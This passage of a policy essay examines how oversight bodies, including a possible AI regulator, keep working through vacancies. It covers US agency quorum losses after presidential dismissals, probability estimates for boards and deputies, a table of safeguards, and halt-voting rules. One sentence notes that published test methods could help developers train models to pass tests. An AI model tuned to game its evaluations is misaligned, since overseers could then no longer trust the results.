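Several seats on a body often fall vacant together. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counted at least eight independent US agencies without a quorum in 2025, largely because Trump had dismissed their members. They included the privacy board and the regulators of consumer products, credit unions and labour relations. *Commission Quorums*, by the law professors Nicholas Bednar and Todd Phillips (2026), links many of these losses to the president's claim of a broad power to dismiss officials. Bednar and Phillips predict in the Yale Journal on Regulation that such losses will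 become more frequent.

Having separate appointers can help, but only if none of them controls too many seats. A board with five seats and a quorum of three can lose two members and still act, so no appointer should control more than two seats. Suppose one appointer controls three seats and another controls two, and each leaves all of its seats empty 20% of the time, independently of the other. The board can't act without the first appointer's members, so it has a quorum only 80% of the time. If three appointers control two, two and one seats under the same assumptions, the board has a quorum about 90% of the time.

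A board's ability to act also depends on its quorum rule. Bednar and Phillips surveyed 76 federal bodies and report in Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* that when Congress sets a quorum by law, it usually requires a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. When the law sets no quorum, commissions often choose rules that let them keep working, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions*. If vacancies were independent, the five-member board could act 99% of the time with a quorum of two, but two people could then make decisions that Congress meant for five.

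A stricter quorum rule can make a board less reliable than a single head. If the five-member board needed four members to act, it could act only 74% of the time. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and generally needs four votes for its main functions. In February 2026 it had two members, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026). Even if the Senate confirmed the two people Trump had just nominated, all four members would generally have to agree for the commission to carry out those functions.

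### What each safeguard protects and what it costs

When someone leaves an oversight body, it can lose authority, knowledge, connections or legitimacy (people's acceptance of its right to judge), and no single safeguard protects all four.

| Safeguard | What it protects best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Knowledge and connections | Poor members stay longer |
| Separate appointers | Authority and legitimacy | More deadlocks |
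| Named deputies | Authority, and knowledge if they share the work | Extra senior staff |
| Limits on dismissal | Authority and legitimacy | Less control by elected leaders |
| Written methods | Knowledge | Methods go out of date |
| Bodies in several countries | Knowledge and legitimacy | Repeated work and unclear responsibility |

Staggered terms keep experienced members on a board when new ones arrive, but they only delay a change of direction. With five seats and seven-year terms, as at the FTC, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president can expect to fill two or three in four years. Lewis cites research by Snyder and Weingast, who found that presidents typically needed only about two years of appointments to win control of the National Labor Relations Board. Fifteen-year terms would slow this down, but the expertise of an AI specialist appointed in 2011 might be out of date by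 2026.

Limiting how many seats one party can hold doesn't stop the president from leaving the other seats empty. The FTC's law lets one party hold no more than three seats, but when the Supreme Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* warns that boards can end up under the control of one party, or even one official. Congress could instead require enough votes that one party can't act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), but this could leave an agency acting slowly or not at all.

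Separate appointers are likely to choose people who disagree, so a vacancy can leave a board evenly split. Federal agencies have limited room to use separate appointers as a safeguard, because the US Constitution has the president nominate their top officials. Companies have more freedom. Anthropic, for example, divides the choice of its directors between a trust and its stockholders.

A deputy may protect an agency against absences with fewer people than a board needs. If a head and a deputy with full power to act are each absent 20% of the time, independently, at least one is present 1 − 0.2², or 96%, of the time. That is slightly better than the five-member board. But the two losses may not be independent. Hezbollah lost both its leader and his designated successor within weeks, and a president may be able to dismiss both an agency's head and its deputy. A career official may be a safer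 choice of deputy than a second political appointee. *Agency Design and Political Control*, Berry and Gersen's study of how agencies distribute federal money, found that agencies with more political appointees at the top responded more to politicians.

Even career officials may have less protection than they used to. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the FTC ruling, noted that a 2026 regulation exempted "tens of thousands" more positions from the usual protections against dismissal. For a body that relies on its staff to carry on without a director, weaker job protection for staff is a greater risk than losing the director.

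The FTC ruling also treats making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them for the government as executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who do these things. If an American AI regulator could fine developers, the president could therefore probably dismiss any of its members. Members of a body that only tested models and published the results might still qualify for protection from dismissal, but the Court didn't define the limits of executive power.

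The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in her job while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that the exception rests on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could hardly claim.

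Written methods and standing permissions don't depend on who can fire whom. The Election Assistance Commission, which helps American states run elections, has a written policy that lets its staff keep testing and certifying voting machines under existing guidelines when the commissioners lack a quorum, according to Just Security. Without a quorum, the commission can hold public hearings but can't vote. An AI testing office could adopt a similar policy, though its test methods would go out of date sooner than those for voting machines. Publishing the methods would help a successor, but it might also help developers train their models to pass the tests.

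Having testing bodies in several countries can protect oversight against a decision by any one government. If three bodies could each test a new model 80% of the time, independently, at least one could do so more than 99% of the time. But their access would not be independent if all three relied on the same developer to grant it. A British institute can publish a warning about an American model, but it can't use an American agency's legal powers. Developers may have to answer the same questions three times, and each body may assume that another has checked the most worrying risk.

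### When extra members help and when they get in the way

The best number of people to involve depends partly on whether it would be worse to miss a dangerous model or to halt a harmless one. Suppose each member of a five-person board has a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless one for dangerous. If all the seats are filled and the members judge independently, the rule for ordering a halt greatly affects how likely the board is to make each mistake.

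| Who can order a halt | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| A single head | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of five members | 99.8% | 23% |
| Any three of five members | 84% | 0.1% |

A five-member board that needs three votes to halt a model catches more dangerous models and stops fewer harmless ones than a single head does, but arranging a vote takes time. Letting any member order a halt is faster and catches almost every dangerous model, but it stops nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. If all five members rely on the same staff briefing, they may make the same mistake, and the board will do little better than one person.

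Opponents who can't prevent an agency's creation bargain for procedures that will hamper it, such as extra chances to appeal and delay, according to *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, adambrown.info's summary of work by the political scientist Terry Moe. An AI company could similarly hamper a regulator by asking for more votes and reviews in the name of careful oversight, so that the regulator seldom reaches a decision.

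An oversight body could get some of the benefits of both designs by letting its head order a halt of a few days that only a majority of the board could extend. A deputy could order the halt if the head were absent. The head would be responsible for the decision to halt, and the board could publish its members' votes on extending it. If the board lacked a quorum, the halt would expire, so the law would also have to name someone else who could extend it.
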